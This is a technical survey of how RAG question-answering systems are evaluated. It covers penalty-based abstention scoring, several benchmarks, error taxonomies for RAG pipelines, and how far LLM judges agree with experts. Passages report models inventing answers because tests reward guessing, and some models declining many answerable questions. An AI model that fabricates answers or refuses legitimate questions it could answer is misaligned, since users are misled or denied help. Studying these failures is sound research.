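$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Answer only if the chance of being right is above |
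|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 67% |
| 4 | 80% |
| 9 | 90% |

Suppose a scan is blurred and the system estimates a 70 per cent chance that the torque reads 160 N·m. If the penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point, answering is worth 0.4 points on average, so the system should answer. If the penalty is 4 points, answering is worth −0.5 points on average, so it should decline.

Plain accuracy is the case $c = 0$, in which any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than a refusal. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves this for every test that marks answers right or wrong and gives no credit for "I don't know". Suppose two systems both know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. One declines the other 40, while the other guesses and gets 10 of them right. On plain accuracy the guesser scores 70 and the other system 60, but a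 penalty of 1 for each wrong answer lowers the guesser's score to 40.

Kalai and colleagues argue that language models keep inventing answers partly because developers tune them to do well on tests that give no credit for admitting ignorance. Nine of the ten well-known tests they examined gave none. Adding a search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, since a guess can still earn points whenever the search finds no clear answer.

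Unanswerable questions weaken the incentive to guess if the test gives a point for declining them. Let $p$ be the chance that the system's answer is correct and $u$ the chance that the documents contain no answer. Answering scores $p$ on average and declining scores $u$, so a system should decline when $u$ is larger than $p$. For example, a system should decline if it is 20 per cent sure of its answer and sees a 30 per cent chance that the documents contain no answer. Wrong answers and needless refusals still both score zero.

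How heavily a test should penalise wrong answers depends on how the system will be used. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) cites evidence of harm from both invented answers and refusals. In one experiment an AI persona invented answers to 52 per cent of unanswerable questions, and users accepted the wrong answer in more than half of those cases. Other research found that users consistently preferred a full answer to a refusal. For questions about flange bolts the penalty should be high, because a wrong torque may cause a leak, while a mechanic who gets no answer only has to spend a few minutes with the manual.

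Kalai and colleagues think it impractical to work out the true harm for every use. They propose putting a threshold into the question itself: answer only if you are more than $t$ confident, because a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. This is the same rule solved for the penalty. (Their paper pairs a threshold of 0.75 with a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3.)

### The same questions with and without evidence

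Itai and colleagues built LIT-RAGBench to test the generator alone. Three native Japanese speakers wrote 54 answerable questions about fictional companies, products and people, so that no model could answer from memory. Each question comes with at least eight chunks of about 512 tokens, in random order. Some chunks contain the evidence and others are only related to it.

The questions fall into four categories, and most belong to two of them:

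- Integration questions need evidence from two or three chunks.
- Reasoning questions need arithmetic or a conclusion that no chunk states.
- Logic questions use different words from the text, as when a rule about electronic devices has to cover earphones.
- Table questions need a value from a table in one of several formats.

The fifth category, abstention, has 60 questions. For 54 of them, the researchers took the answerable questions and removed the chunks containing the evidence. Three others have contradictory evidence, and the last three have a chunk that breaks off too early. The full set has 114 questions, which the researchers also translated into English. GPT-4.1, one of the 15 models under test, judged every answer against a reference, but comparing a short answer with a reference leaves little room for bias towards its own answers.

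GPT-5 had the best overall score, 87.2 per cent in both languages. The table gives averages over the two languages for six of the models.

| Model | Four answerable categories, average right | Abstention category, right | Answerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 69% | 95.8% | 25.9% |
| GPT-5 | 84% | 91.7% | 6.5% |
| Qwen3-235B (instruct version) | 84% | 88.3% | 8.3% |
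| o3 | 87% | 82.5% | 4.6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 84% | 82.5% | 2.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33% | 71.7% | 21.3% |

Claude Sonnet 4 was the best at abstaining and the only model the researchers single out for noticing every contradiction between sources. It also declined more answerable questions than any other model, so refusals probably explain most of the answerable questions it missed. Frequent refusals don't always come from caution, since Llama 3.1 8B declined about a fifth of the answerable questions but still answered more than a quarter of the questions in the abstention category.

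Whether Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-5 did better depends on the penalty. If the category averages are treated as shares of questions, Claude answered about 5 per cent of the answerable questions wrongly and GPT-5 about 9 per cent. With equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, GPT-5 scores higher up to a penalty of about 1.8, and Claude scores higher above that. The test is too small to determine this threshold precisely.

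Claude also declined 8 of the 54 answerable questions in Japanese but 20 of the same 54 in English. A single over-abstention rate can therefore hide a large effect of wording or translation, so a company with manuals in several languages should measure the rate in each language.

Large tables caused needless refusals in many models. The researchers split tables longer than 512 tokens into chunks, copied the headers into each chunk and then shuffled the chunks. Nearly all models failed to find the requested value, and they often refused to answer even though the chunks contained all the evidence. Copying the headers had helped a lot with the Gujarat report, but it was not enough here. A developer could avoid part of the problem by putting the chunks back in page order before the generator reads them.

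Most models declined to answer when a chunk broke off too early, but they often made up a reply to vaguer questions that general knowledge could answer, such as "How should I tighten flange bolts?" A model can produce a sensible procedure without the manual, and the user will assume that it came from the manual.

### What overall accuracy hides in XL-DocBench

The overall scores in *XL-DocBench* mix the two abilities. They can be separated with a little arithmetic, because the paper publishes a score for the unanswerable type. That type has 214 questions, which leaves 1,305 others. (Four of these also have no answer, too few to matter.)

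GPT-5.2 reading page images got 348 of the 1,519 questions right (22.9 per cent). These include 189 of the 214 unanswerable questions (88.3 per cent), so it got 159 of the 1,305 answerable ones right (12 per cent). The next table gives the same breakdown for other systems. Its last column shows the score each would get if half the questions had no answer.

| System | Unanswerable, declined | Others, right | All questions | If half had no answer |
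|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, page images | 88.3% | 12% | 22.9% | 50% |
| GPT-5.2, page text | 83.6% | 22% | 30.9% | 53% |
| GPT-5.4, page text | 70.6% | 32% | 37.3% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, page text | 66.8% | 35% | 39.8% | 51% |
| Kimi-K2.5, page text | 39.7% | 35% | 35.8% | 37% |
| SimpleDoc with GPT-5.4 | 60.7% | 41% | 44.0% | 51% |
| MDocAgent with GPT-5.4 | 22.0% | 37% | 35.0% | 30% |
| A program that always declines | 100% | 0% | 14% | 50% |

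When reading page images, GPT-5.2 declined 88 per cent of unanswerable questions, the best score of the 27 systems, but had one of the worst scores overall. It may have declined many answerable questions too, but the paper doesn't separate refusals from wrong answers on those. If it had also declined 88 per cent of the answerable questions, it would have needed to get all of the remaining 12 per cent right to reach its score. It probably attempted somewhat more than that and got a good number wrong.

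MDocAgent, in which several agents work on retrieved pages, shows the opposite pattern. Compared with GPT-5.4 reading the text directly, it got about 69 more of the 1,305 answerable questions right and about 104 fewer of the 214 unanswerable ones. Its overall score is 2.3 points lower, but that figure alone does not show that MDocAgent finds more answers and also more often gives one when none exists.

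The last column shows how much the mix of questions matters. If half the questions on a test were unanswerable, most of these systems would score about the same as a program that always declines. Test makers should therefore report results for answerable and unanswerable questions separately, and a company should find out how often its own users ask for something its manuals don't contain.

The scoring of refusals could also miss unsupported answers. In the paper's outline of its scoring program, a response to an unanswerable question counts as correct if the final answer contains a refusal phrase. If a system replied that the manual gives no M24 torque but then guessed 500 N·m, it could pass.

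### Why partly relevant pages prompt an answer

*XL-DocBench* attributes MDocAgent's low score on unanswerable questions to its retrieved pages, which are partly relevant and lead the model to answer. The paper's other results support this only in part. All five models refused at similarly low rates inside MDocAgent, from 18.7 to 24.8 per cent, although their rates ranged from 39.7 to 83.6 per cent when they read the full text directly. This suggests that the pipeline mattered more than the model. But SimpleDoc also retrieves pages, and the same five models refused 55.6 to 76.2 per cent of the time with it. Kimi-K2.5 even refused more often with SimpleDoc than when it read the full text.

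Shen, Wang and colleagues, in *Are We on the Right Way to Assess Document Retrieval-Augmented Generation?*, observed the same behaviour in MDocAgent on other material. Their test, Double-Bench, has 5,168 questions on 3,276 documents in six languages. M3DocRAG, a simple pipeline, usually declined to answer when its search had failed, while MDocAgent and another complex pipeline, ViDoRAG, tried to answer almost every question.

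The scoring favoured systems that guessed. MDocAgent got 64.5 per cent of the questions right, ViDoRAG 53.6 per cent and M3DocRAG 45.1 per cent. MDocAgent's search also succeeded more often than M3DocRAG's (68.8 against 60.8 per cent), so guessing does not explain the whole gap. But MDocAgent's search failed on 31.2 per cent of the questions and its answers were wrong on only 22.9 per cent, so it gave a right or partly right answer without the full evidence on at least 8 per cent. GPT-4o, given no documents, gave partly right answers to 74.8 per cent of the single-step questions.

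In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) define a text as sufficient for a question if a plausible answer follows from the information in it. Applying this definition doesn't require knowing the right answer, so a model can judge whether a text is sufficient. Gemini 1.5 Pro's labels matched human labels on 93 per cent of 115 examples.

In the pump manual, the torque table is closely related to the M24 question but insufficient to answer it, because the table stops at M20. Two isolated rows for the M16 bolt, giving 150 and 160 with no revision named, are also insufficient, because neither row shows which value to use. For a question that doesn't name a revision, the Revision B table counts as sufficient even though its answer is out of date, because the definition concerns what the text supports, not whether it is true.

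Joren and colleagues found that models correctly answered 35 to 62 per cent of the questions for which the text was insufficient. Some of these questions had only two possible answers. In other cases, the text supplied part of a chain of facts and the model remembered the rest, or the question was ambiguous and the model guessed the right interpretation. Partly relevant text therefore makes guessing more successful on questions about public facts. A model has no memory of an unpublished manual to fill such gaps, so guessing would produce wrong answers.

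The study also found that models declined to answer less often when given retrieved text. The refusal rate fell from 84.1 to 52 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 100 to 18.6 per cent for Gemini 1.5 Pro and from 34.4 to 31.2 per cent for GPT-4o. Joren and colleagues suspect that any text on the subject makes a model more confident. Some of this drop is desirable, though, because the rates cover all questions, including those that the retrieved text did answer.

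Training probably adds to the problem. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 sets of questions, mostly without retrieval. One of the hardest kinds was questions whose accompanying text lacks a necessary detail, as a partly relevant page does. Some of these were mathematics problems with the facts deleted, leaving only the final question.

Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning declined to answer 24 per cent less often than the models they came from. They often invented the missing facts, and sometimes gave a definite answer even though their reasoning expressed doubt. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that rewarding only verifiably correct answers in training teaches models to always answer. The model they used to judge answers agreed with human labels on only 88 per cent of a sample, so small differences in their results mean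 little.

The newest evidence is more favourable to retrieval. Thakur and colleagues tested 27 models in 40 configurations, running many of the models both with and without a reasoning mode. The questions are about the computer game Minecraft, and the searchable collection is a copy of wiki pages from 31 March 2025. The 300 unanswerable questions are about things that the wiki covered only later, such as how many armour points copper horse armour gives. The older pages list leather, iron, gold and diamond horse armour, so the search finds the right subject but not the fact, much as it would for the M24 bolt.

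In Thakur and colleagues' study, a single search raised the rate of correct refusals in 38 of the 40 configurations, compared with no search. This seems to contradict Joren and colleagues, but the two studies measured different things. Thakur and colleagues counted refusals only on unanswerable questions, where search results can help show that the answer is missing. For example, a list of four other kinds of horse armour is a good clue that the fifth is missing. The models in the two studies are also about two years apart.

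Letting the models judge their own evidence and search up to two more times undid part of the gain. Correct refusals fell in 30 of the 40 configurations, while accuracy on the answerable questions rose only from 68.5 to 69.3 per cent. Retrieving ten chunks instead of five also lowered the refusal rate, as did adding query rewriting and a reranker. Each of these changes gives the model more text related to the subject, or more closely related text, but not the missing fact.

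Thakur and colleagues tested the effect of related text more directly. Every question opens with a short scene from the game, much as a mechanic describes the situation before asking about a bolt. The scene draws the search towards the pages it came from, and for 71.3 per cent of the unanswerable questions the search returned at least one of them. When the researchers removed the scene, all ten models correctly refused more often.

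Without retrieval, turning on reasoning lowered correct refusals in 8 of 13 models and raised them in none, mostly because models denied the question's premise instead of admitting they didn't know. This result changes if premise denials count as refusals. With retrieval, the effect of reasoning varied by model.

### A vendor's test with missing documents

Commercial systems differ in the same way. Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026) compared three of them in *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, using 1,000 short factual questions asked three times each. The authors work for CustomGPT.ai, which sells one of the three systems, so their choices deserve extra scrutiny, though they disclose this, publish their logs, and report that their product came last on their main measure.

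They uploaded one web document per question to each system. For 18 questions, the document turned out not to contain the answer. They kept these as "canaries", questions that a system should decline if it answers only from its documents. They scored a wrong answer at −4, which sets the confidence threshold for answering at 80 per cent, and gave −4 to any answer to a canary, even a true one.

| System | Right answers | Declined | Score with penalty | Canary trials answered |
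|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, with GPT-5.4 | 94.8% | 3.3% | 0.862 | 22.2% |
| Google, with Gemini 3 Flash | 96.8% | 0.2% | 0.793 | 98.1% |
| CustomGPT.ai, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86.6% | 11.1% | 0.767 | 16.7% |

Google's system gave the most correct answers and answered 53 of the 54 canary trials. Of those 53 answers, 33 were true, so the problem doesn't show up in its accuracy. The gap between Google's system and the other two is far too large to be due to chance. The difference between those two comes from 18 questions and isn't meaningful.

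Scoring a true but unsupported answer at −4 is debatable. Such an answer satisfies a user who wants the fact but misleads one who wants to know what the manual says. Without the rule, Google's system would have scored about 0.85, and the three systems would have ranked in the same order. CustomGPT.ai overtakes Google at a penalty of about 5.6 (a threshold of 85 per cent), but OpenAI's system leads at every penalty from 1 to 9.

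In the logs, CustomGPT.ai declined answerable questions 289 times, or in about one trial in ten. In 258 of those cases its search had returned no sources, so the search had failed and the generator was right to decline. The search had returned sources in only 31 cases, about 1 per cent of the trials, and only these could be over-abstention in the strict sense.

The OpenAI and Google systems received a message telling them to decline when the documents lacked the answer, but CustomGPT.ai's system, the authors' own product, did not. If anything, this put CustomGPT.ai's system at a disadvantage. The test gives little evidence about long manuals, because each question had a single web page and a short answer.

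### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is an instruction to decline when the text doesn't contain the answer. In Kirichenko and colleagues' experiments, such a system prompt increased correct refusals without adding many needless ones. A stricter prompt can make models refuse too often. When Thakur and colleagues used a prompt from another test to tell models to rely only on the supplied text, the models declined many answerable questions.

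Instructions to abstain also fail when the text is wrong. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) gave small models five passages per question. In one condition, the researchers replaced the right answer in one passage with a plausible wrong answer, and the other four passages contained no answer. They counted only abstention as correct.

This standard is demanding and conflicts with Joren and colleagues' definition, under which the altered passage would be sufficient. If someone changed 160 to 170 in the only copy of the pump table, no reader could tell from the table alone. Under two of the study's policies, the model was also asked the question without any documents, for comparison. This may expose a false public fact but can't expose a false figure in an unpublished manual.

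Another approach leaves the generator unchanged and adds a separate check on whether to show its answer. The simplest check blocks every answer for which the text is insufficient, but 35 to 62 per cent of those answers are correct. Joren and colleagues instead combined the sufficiency label with the model's own estimate of its confidence to predict which answers were wrong. The developer then sets a threshold, which determines the share of questions the system answers.

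At the best settings, using the sufficiency label together with confidence, rather than confidence alone, raised the share of correct answers among those given by more than 10 per cent for a small Gemma model. For Gemini 1.5 Pro the gain was over 5 per cent when it answered about 70 per cent of the questions, which left the other 30 per cent unanswered. On the hardest set of questions, the label did not help the Gemma model. Measuring confidence can also take a lot of computation, since for the open models the method sampled 20 answers to every question.

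Developers can also train a model to decline to answer. Joren and colleagues tried this by replacing some training answers with "I don't know". The models often gave more correct answers afterwards, but they still invented answers more often than they declined. One Mistral model declined more often but gave fewer correct answers.

Recent work uses the penalty rule as a reward during training. According to *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026), TruthRL gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong one, which by the formula above teaches the model to answer when it is more than 50 per cent sure. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for refusing cut wrong answers without severely reducing performance, mainly in larger models.

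A fixed penalty builds one threshold into the model. Another method, Reinforced Hesitation, trains a separate model for each penalty, so a pump company that wanted a 50 per cent threshold for its sales staff and 90 per cent for its mechanics would need two models. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* proposes a way to train one model that follows whatever threshold it receives, and reports that the model keeps most of its general ability. A test of such a model has to include several thresholds to show whether the model adjusts its refusals when the threshold changes.

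## Finding out why an answer is wrong

A mechanic asks what torque Revision C gives for a lubricated M16 bolt, and the system replies 150 N·m instead of 160. Several faults could produce this answer. The parser may have misread a digit, or the splitter may have cut the table off from its "Revision C" heading. The retriever may have ranked the right table too low, or the reranker may have dropped it. The generator may have received the right table along with another and copied from the wrong one. Each fault needs a different repair, and you can't tell from the answer alone which one occurred.

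A developer can find out why an answer is wrong by saving the output of every step: the parsed page, the chunks, the retriever's list, the reranker's list and the text that reached the generator. The developer looks in each for the value 160 with its row, column and revision. The earliest step whose output lacks any of these needs repair, and if all of them reached the generator, the generator misread them. This takes several minutes per question, so with hundreds of wrong answers developers need summary figures or a program that sorts the errors.

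### Splitting accuracy in two

The most useful summary figure separates the questions for which the search found all the gold evidence from the rest:

$$\text{accuracy} = P(\text{found}) \times A_{\text{found}} + P(\text{not found}) \times A_{\text{not found}}$$

$A_{\text{found}}$ and $A_{\text{not found}}$ are the accuracies on each group. Two invented systems that each answer 59 of 100 questions correctly show why the split matters.

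| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence found | 70 questions | 90 questions |
| Right when found | 56 (80%) | 57 (63%) |
| Right when not found | 3 of 30 (10%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |
| Overall accuracy | 59% | 59% |
| Accuracy if the search always succeeded | 80% | 63% |
| Accuracy if the generator always read found evidence correctly | 73% | 92% |

For system A, the calculation is 0.70 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.59. Its developers would gain most from improving its search, while system B needs a better generator.

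The estimate in the "search always succeeded" row assumes that questions with missing evidence are otherwise as easy as the rest. They are often harder, so the estimate may be too high. An oracle-page test measures the effect of successful search directly. A high $A_{\text{not found}}$ is also a warning sign that the system is answering from memory or guessing correctly by luck, or that the gold evidence is incomplete.

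In *A Domain-Aware Pipeline for Structured Extraction and Retrieval-Augmented Question Answering*, Iorsh, Kapitonov and colleagues (2026) report results for 100 questions about physics papers on superconductors. Many questions ask for a material's critical temperature, below which it conducts electricity without resistance. Keyword search returned the right paper in its first five results for 47 questions, but the supporting passage in its first ten for only 23. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, then declined 88 questions and answered 4 correctly. When the model received the supporting passage, its accuracy was 18.2 per cent, which fits 4 correct answers out of 22.

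Iorsh and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is finding the passage, not generating the answer. The split doesn't clearly support this. If the passage reached the model for 22 questions, perfect search would raise accuracy to about 18 per cent, while perfect reading would raise it to at least 22 per cent. The model must have declined at least ten questions despite having the evidence. Both stages were weak, so fixing only one would have improved accuracy little.

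### What page labels add

Page labels can also show when a system took a right answer from the wrong page, provided the system has to cite the page it used. For example, it might correctly answer 290 N·m for the lubricated M20 bolt in Revision C but read the value from the Revision B table.

| Answer | Page cited | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 290 | Revision C table | The system read the right cell |
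| 290 | Revision B table | The answer is right by luck, and the same mistake on the M16 bolt would give 150 |
| 390 | Revision C table | The system found the page but read the dry column |
| 390 | Revision B table | The system used the wrong page and the wrong column |

*CiteVQA* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens with 1,897 questions about 711 PDF files. Each of 20 models had to answer and draw boxes around the supporting regions of the page. The strict score counts an answer only if both the answer and the cited region are right.

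| Model | Answer score (out of 100) | Strict score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1 | 59.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 86.1 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 85.9 | 17.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 84.5 | 65.4 |

The answer scores are almost equal, but the strict scores differ by up to 58 points. Some of that difference may reflect how well a model draws boxes, which matters less to a mechanic who only needs a page number. The researchers also used models such as Gemini 3 Flash to assemble the evidence, so the scores may favour Gemini's choice of regions.

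*LitTraceQA* (2026), a test on research papers, separately scores whether the system finds the right paper, locates the evidence and answers correctly, and gives a joint score that requires all three. Like an oracle-page test, it can also give the system the evidence, or only the right paper. Comparing the results shows how much of the loss comes from finding the paper and how much from finding the passage within it.

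### Sixteen types of error

Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025), in *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, divide errors more finely, into sixteen types across four stages. They built an ordinary RAG system with chunks of 128 tokens, dense search, a reranker that kept five of eight chunks, and Llama 3 8B, a small model, as the generator. They ran it on 3,108 English questions about finance, law and medicine. The last two columns show how many errors an automatic classifier assigned to each type before and after the researchers improved the system.

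| Stage | Type | What goes wrong | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chunking | Overchunking | Chunks are too small to make sense | 0 | 0 |
| Chunking | Underchunking | Chunks mix several topics | 32 | 10 |
| Chunking | Context mismatch | A cut separates a fact from what explains it | 207 | 78 |
| Retrieval | Missed retrieval | The search does not return the needed chunk | 229 | 122 |
| Retrieval | Low relevance | Results relate only loosely to the question | 33 | 8 |
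| Retrieval | Semantic drift | Results match the keywords but not the meaning | 0 | 0 |
| Reranking | Low recall | The reranker drops a needed chunk | 53 | 28 |
| Reranking | Low precision | The reranker keeps irrelevant chunks | 6 | 0 |
| Generation | Abstention failure | The model answers when it should decline | 6 | 5 |
| Generation | Fabricated content | The model invents facts for an answerable question | 34 | 53 |
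| Generation | Parametric overreliance | The model uses its training instead of the text | 4 | 0 |
| Generation | Incomplete answer | Important details are missing | 17 | 26 |
| Generation | Misinterpretation | The model misreads the text | 178 | 164 |
| Generation | Contextual misalignment | The answer is true but beside the point | 14 | 8 |
| Generation | Chronological inconsistency | Dates or their order are wrong | 3 | 13 |
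| Generation | Numerical error | Figures or calculations are wrong | 16 | 19 |
| | All errors | | 832 | 534 |

One question in the paper is why the Philippines is prone to typhoons. The search ranked the chunk with the answer low because the chunk calls the Philippines only "the country". This is a context mismatch. Another question is which stock exchange a company called Retail Emporium trades on. The answer is not in the documents, but irrelevant chunks mentioned New York, and the model answered "The New York Stock Exchange", which is a low-precision error. In a third example, a numerical error, the model correctly named the company that had reduced its debts more, but it added two figures together and gave the reduction as $50 million instead of $30 million.

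### How the automatic classifier works

The classifier works through six steps.

1. GPT-4o compares each answer with the reference answer and the source documents, and marks it right or wrong.
2. The program identifies the gold chunks for each wrong answer. The test names only the right document, so GPT-4o mini reads that document's chunks ten times and lists the necessary ones. The program keeps those it listed more than eight times.
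3. If more than half of the gold chunks reached the generator, the program assigns the error to generation. It does the same if there are no gold chunks, because the question then probably has no answer.
4. Otherwise, if the reranker dropped a gold chunk that the retriever had found, the program assigns the error to reranking.
5. If not, GPT-4o mini lists the key concepts in the question and checks whether each appears in a gold chunk. If fewer than 80 per cent do, the program assigns the error to chunking, and otherwise to retrieval.
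6. GPT-4o mini picks an error type within that stage ten times, and the program takes the most frequent choice.

Suppose the search misses the Revision C torque table because its chunk has lost the revision heading. The chunk contains three of the question's four concepts (torque, lubricated and M16, but not Revision C). Because this is 75 per cent of the concepts, the program assigns the error to chunking.

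Leung and colleagues annotated 406 of the 832 errors by hand and confirmed that 377 answers were wrong. They did the work themselves because it requires a detailed understanding of RAG systems. The next table compares their labels with the classifier's on the 377 errors.

| Stage | People | Classifier | Same label from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chunking | 77 | 83 | 49 |
| Retrieval | 161 | 127 | 85 |
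| Reranking | 46 | 45 | 22 |
| Generation | 93 | 122 | 62 |
| All | 377 | 377 | 218 (57.8%) |

The classifier matched people's judgements only moderately more often than a program that always answered "retrieval", which would have matched them on 43 per cent of the errors. It also assigned too many errors to the generator. Of the 122 it assigned there, people traced 60 to an earlier stage.

The rule in step 3 probably causes some of this. Suppose a question asks for the mean lubricated torque and each of the three table rows is in a separate chunk. If only two rows reach the generator, the program assigns the error to generation, although no model could calculate the mean without the third. The annotators instead looked for the earliest stage that had gone wrong.

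The classifier agreed with people on the exact error type only 40.3 per cent of the time. Its ten votes were unanimous for 388 of the 832 errors, so a consistent label isn't necessarily correct.

### What the error counts show

Missed retrieval, context mismatch and misinterpretation account for 614 of the 832 errors, or 74 per cent. The misinterpretation count is probably too high, because most generation errors were labelled as misinterpretation and people moved about half of the generation errors to other stages.

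Fabricated content accounts for only 4 per cent of errors. Leung and colleagues suggest that RAG developers should worry less about invention and more about chunking and retrieval. This is sensible advice about what to fix, but the 4 per cent doesn't include every invented answer that users see, because the classifier assigns each error to one stage. If the search misses a page and the model then makes up a value, the error counts as missed retrieval.

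The researchers then split documents at sentence boundaries instead of at a fixed length, and passed more chunks to the generator. Accuracy rose from 73.3 to 82.8 per cent. Chunking errors fell from 239 to 88 and retrieval errors from 262 to 130, while generation errors rose slightly from 272 to 288. Some questions that used to fail at retrieval probably now fail at generation. The classifier also counts a failure as a generation error when over half of the gold chunks reach the generator, which is more likely when more chunks are passed. The researchers made both changes at once, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

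### Other lists of failures

An older list by Barnett, Kurniawan and colleagues (2024), in *Seven Failure Points When Engineering a Retrieval Augmented Generation System*, came from three systems: a tool for reviewing research papers, a tutor for university students, and a question-answering system on 4,017 biomedical documents. Its seven failures are:

- The documents do not contain the answer.
- The right document ranks too low.
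- The system retrieves the document but drops it before generation.
- The model doesn't extract the answer from the text.
- The answer has the wrong format.
- The answer is too specific or too general.
- The answer is incomplete.

Barnett and colleagues argue that developers can fully validate a RAG system only while it is in use, because they can't predict what users will ask.

*Doctor-RAG* (Jiao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) diagnoses failures in agents, which can also go wrong by searching for the wrong thing. Its diagnosis model first checks whether the answer is right in substance and wrong only in form, which is a format error. If not, it checks whether the agent had retrieved enough evidence. If so, the failure is a reasoning error. If not, it is a retriever error when the search query was sound and a search error when the query was misguided. The model also marks the earliest faulty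 step, so that the system can keep the work before it and redo only the rest.

The three lists classify failures on the pump manual differently.

| Failure | Barnett and colleagues | Leung and colleagues | Jiao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chunk loses the heading "Revision C" | No type | Context mismatch | No type |
| The retriever ranks the right table too low | Missed the top-ranked documents | Missed retrieval | Retriever error |
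| An agent searches for M20 instead of M16 | No type | No type | Search error |
| The generator copies the dry value | Not extracted | Misinterpretation | Reasoning error |
| The system invents a torque for the M24 bolt | Missing content | Abstention failure | No type |
| The system writes "160 N·m" and the key has "160" | No type | No type | Format error |

Jiao and colleagues trained their diagnosis model on labels from a larger model, Qwen3.5-Plus. The trained model gave the same label as the larger one on 81.3 per cent of 3,131 failed runs, but this doesn't show how often people would agree with either model. The system repaired 22.1 per cent of runs when the two labels matched and 10.5 per cent when they differed. Much of that gap is probably because some failures are easier both to diagnose and to repair. When the researchers repeated the repair on the 587 runs where the labels differed,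 using the larger model's labels raised the success rate only from 17.2 to 19.8 per cent.

The method also starts from runs that researchers already know failed. A company doesn't know which of its system's answers to users are wrong, so it would need another way to choose which answers to repair.

### Why error frequencies do not carry over

The larger model labelled 52 per cent of the failures in *Doctor-RAG* as retriever errors, 22 per cent as search errors, 13 per cent as reasoning errors and 12 per cent as format errors. In the original system of Leung and colleagues, retrieval caused 31 per cent of failures and generation caused 33 per cent. The systems, documents, questions and definitions all differ, so these figures don't show that agents search worse.

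The choice of documents alone can change which errors appear. Leung and colleagues also ran their system on CLAPnq, a set of questions about Wikipedia, and found no chunking errors. People had already divided those documents into self-contained paragraphs.

In *FAIR-RAG*, Aghajani Asl, Asgari-Bidhendi and Minaei-Bidgoli (2025) examined 200 errors by a system that keeps searching until one of its modules judges the evidence sufficient. On TriviaQA, a set of short factual questions, 47 per cent of the errors came from retrieval. On the three sets that require several facts, faulty judgements about the evidence became a major cause, at 28 to 32 per cent. They count a fact missing from the whole collection as a retrieval failure, whereas Leung and colleagues leave such gaps out of their list.

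Improving a system also changes the share of each type of error. Leung and colleagues' two changes raised the share of generation errors from 33 to 54 per cent, although the number of these errors hardly changed. A pump company therefore can't rely on published percentages, or on last year's percentages for its own system, to decide what to fix. It would learn more by tracing 50 of its current errors by hand.

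### When exact match marks a right answer wrong

Format errors are grading errors. The 376 format errors in *Doctor-RAG* were answers that the larger model judged correct in substance but exact match marked wrong.

*Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) shows how badly a scoring error can distort an experiment. The paper compared a model's answers with no hint and with a wrong hint. The scoring program rejected correct answers that ended with a source marker, even though the prompt had asked for the marker. It accepted 154 of 400 answers without a hint and none of 400 with one, so the hint appeared to have a strong effect. When the researchers deleted the markers, all 800 answers passed and the effect disappeared.

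In the same study, the program also rejected "115 students" because the answer key had only the number. Reading a sample of rejected answers is an easy way to find such faults.

### How often model judges disagree with experts

A model judge can accept "115 students", but it makes other mistakes. The usual check compares its verdicts with those of people. Simple agreement can be misleading, because two graders who each accept 90 per cent of answers at random would agree on 82 per cent. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

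$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance.

*QuArch* (2025), a test on computer architecture, is the closest of these studies to engineering manuals. Eleven experts graded 925 answers as correct, partly correct or incorrect. The judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed with their consensus on 89.4 per cent. *QuArch* reports 90.9 per cent agreement between experts, but it seems to count them as disagreeing only when one graded an answer correct and another graded it incorrect, so their agreement on the three grades may be lower.

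Judges agree with experts less often when the grades are finer. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), judges matched the combined labels of five experts on 89 and 92 per cent of items for two ratings, but on only 66.7 per cent for a five-level score, though 98.5 per cent of grades on that score were within one level of the experts'. In *PRBench* (2025), a test of professional reasoning, the better judges reached a kappa of about 0.60 with experts. Two experts reached 0.59 with each other, so the clarity of the grading criteria may be limiting agreement there.

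Judges can also err more in one direction. *Beyond Case Law* (2026), on questions about statutes, reports that its judge agreed with human raters on 88.3 per cent of answers, a kappa of about 0.74. The judge wrongly rejected 10.8 per cent of answers and wrongly accepted 0.9 per cent, so it accepted 62.1 per cent overall where people accepted 72.0. The human raters were two of the researchers, who had the official answers but were not lawyers. Barnett and colleagues also found their automatic grader stricter than people, though their reviewers were not biomedical experts and may have missed errors that the grader caught.

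A test maker can correct for a known bias. In *Beyond Case Law*, the judge accepted 85 per cent of the answers that people accepted and 3.2 per cent of those that people rejected. If it accepts a share $s$ of another system's answers, the estimated true accuracy is

$$\frac{s - 0.032}{0.85 - 0.032}$$

A measured score of 50 per cent would therefore become about 57 per cent. This adjustment works only if the judge makes the same kinds of mistakes on both systems, and *BenGER* (2026), a test on German law, gives reason to doubt that. It rates whether a judge could replace a human reviewer, with 0.5 as the pass mark. Measured against one expert's grades, GPT-5.4 mini scored 0.60 on solutions written by people and 0.00 on solutions written by models. So a judge that has passed a check on human answers still needs a check on the system's own answers.

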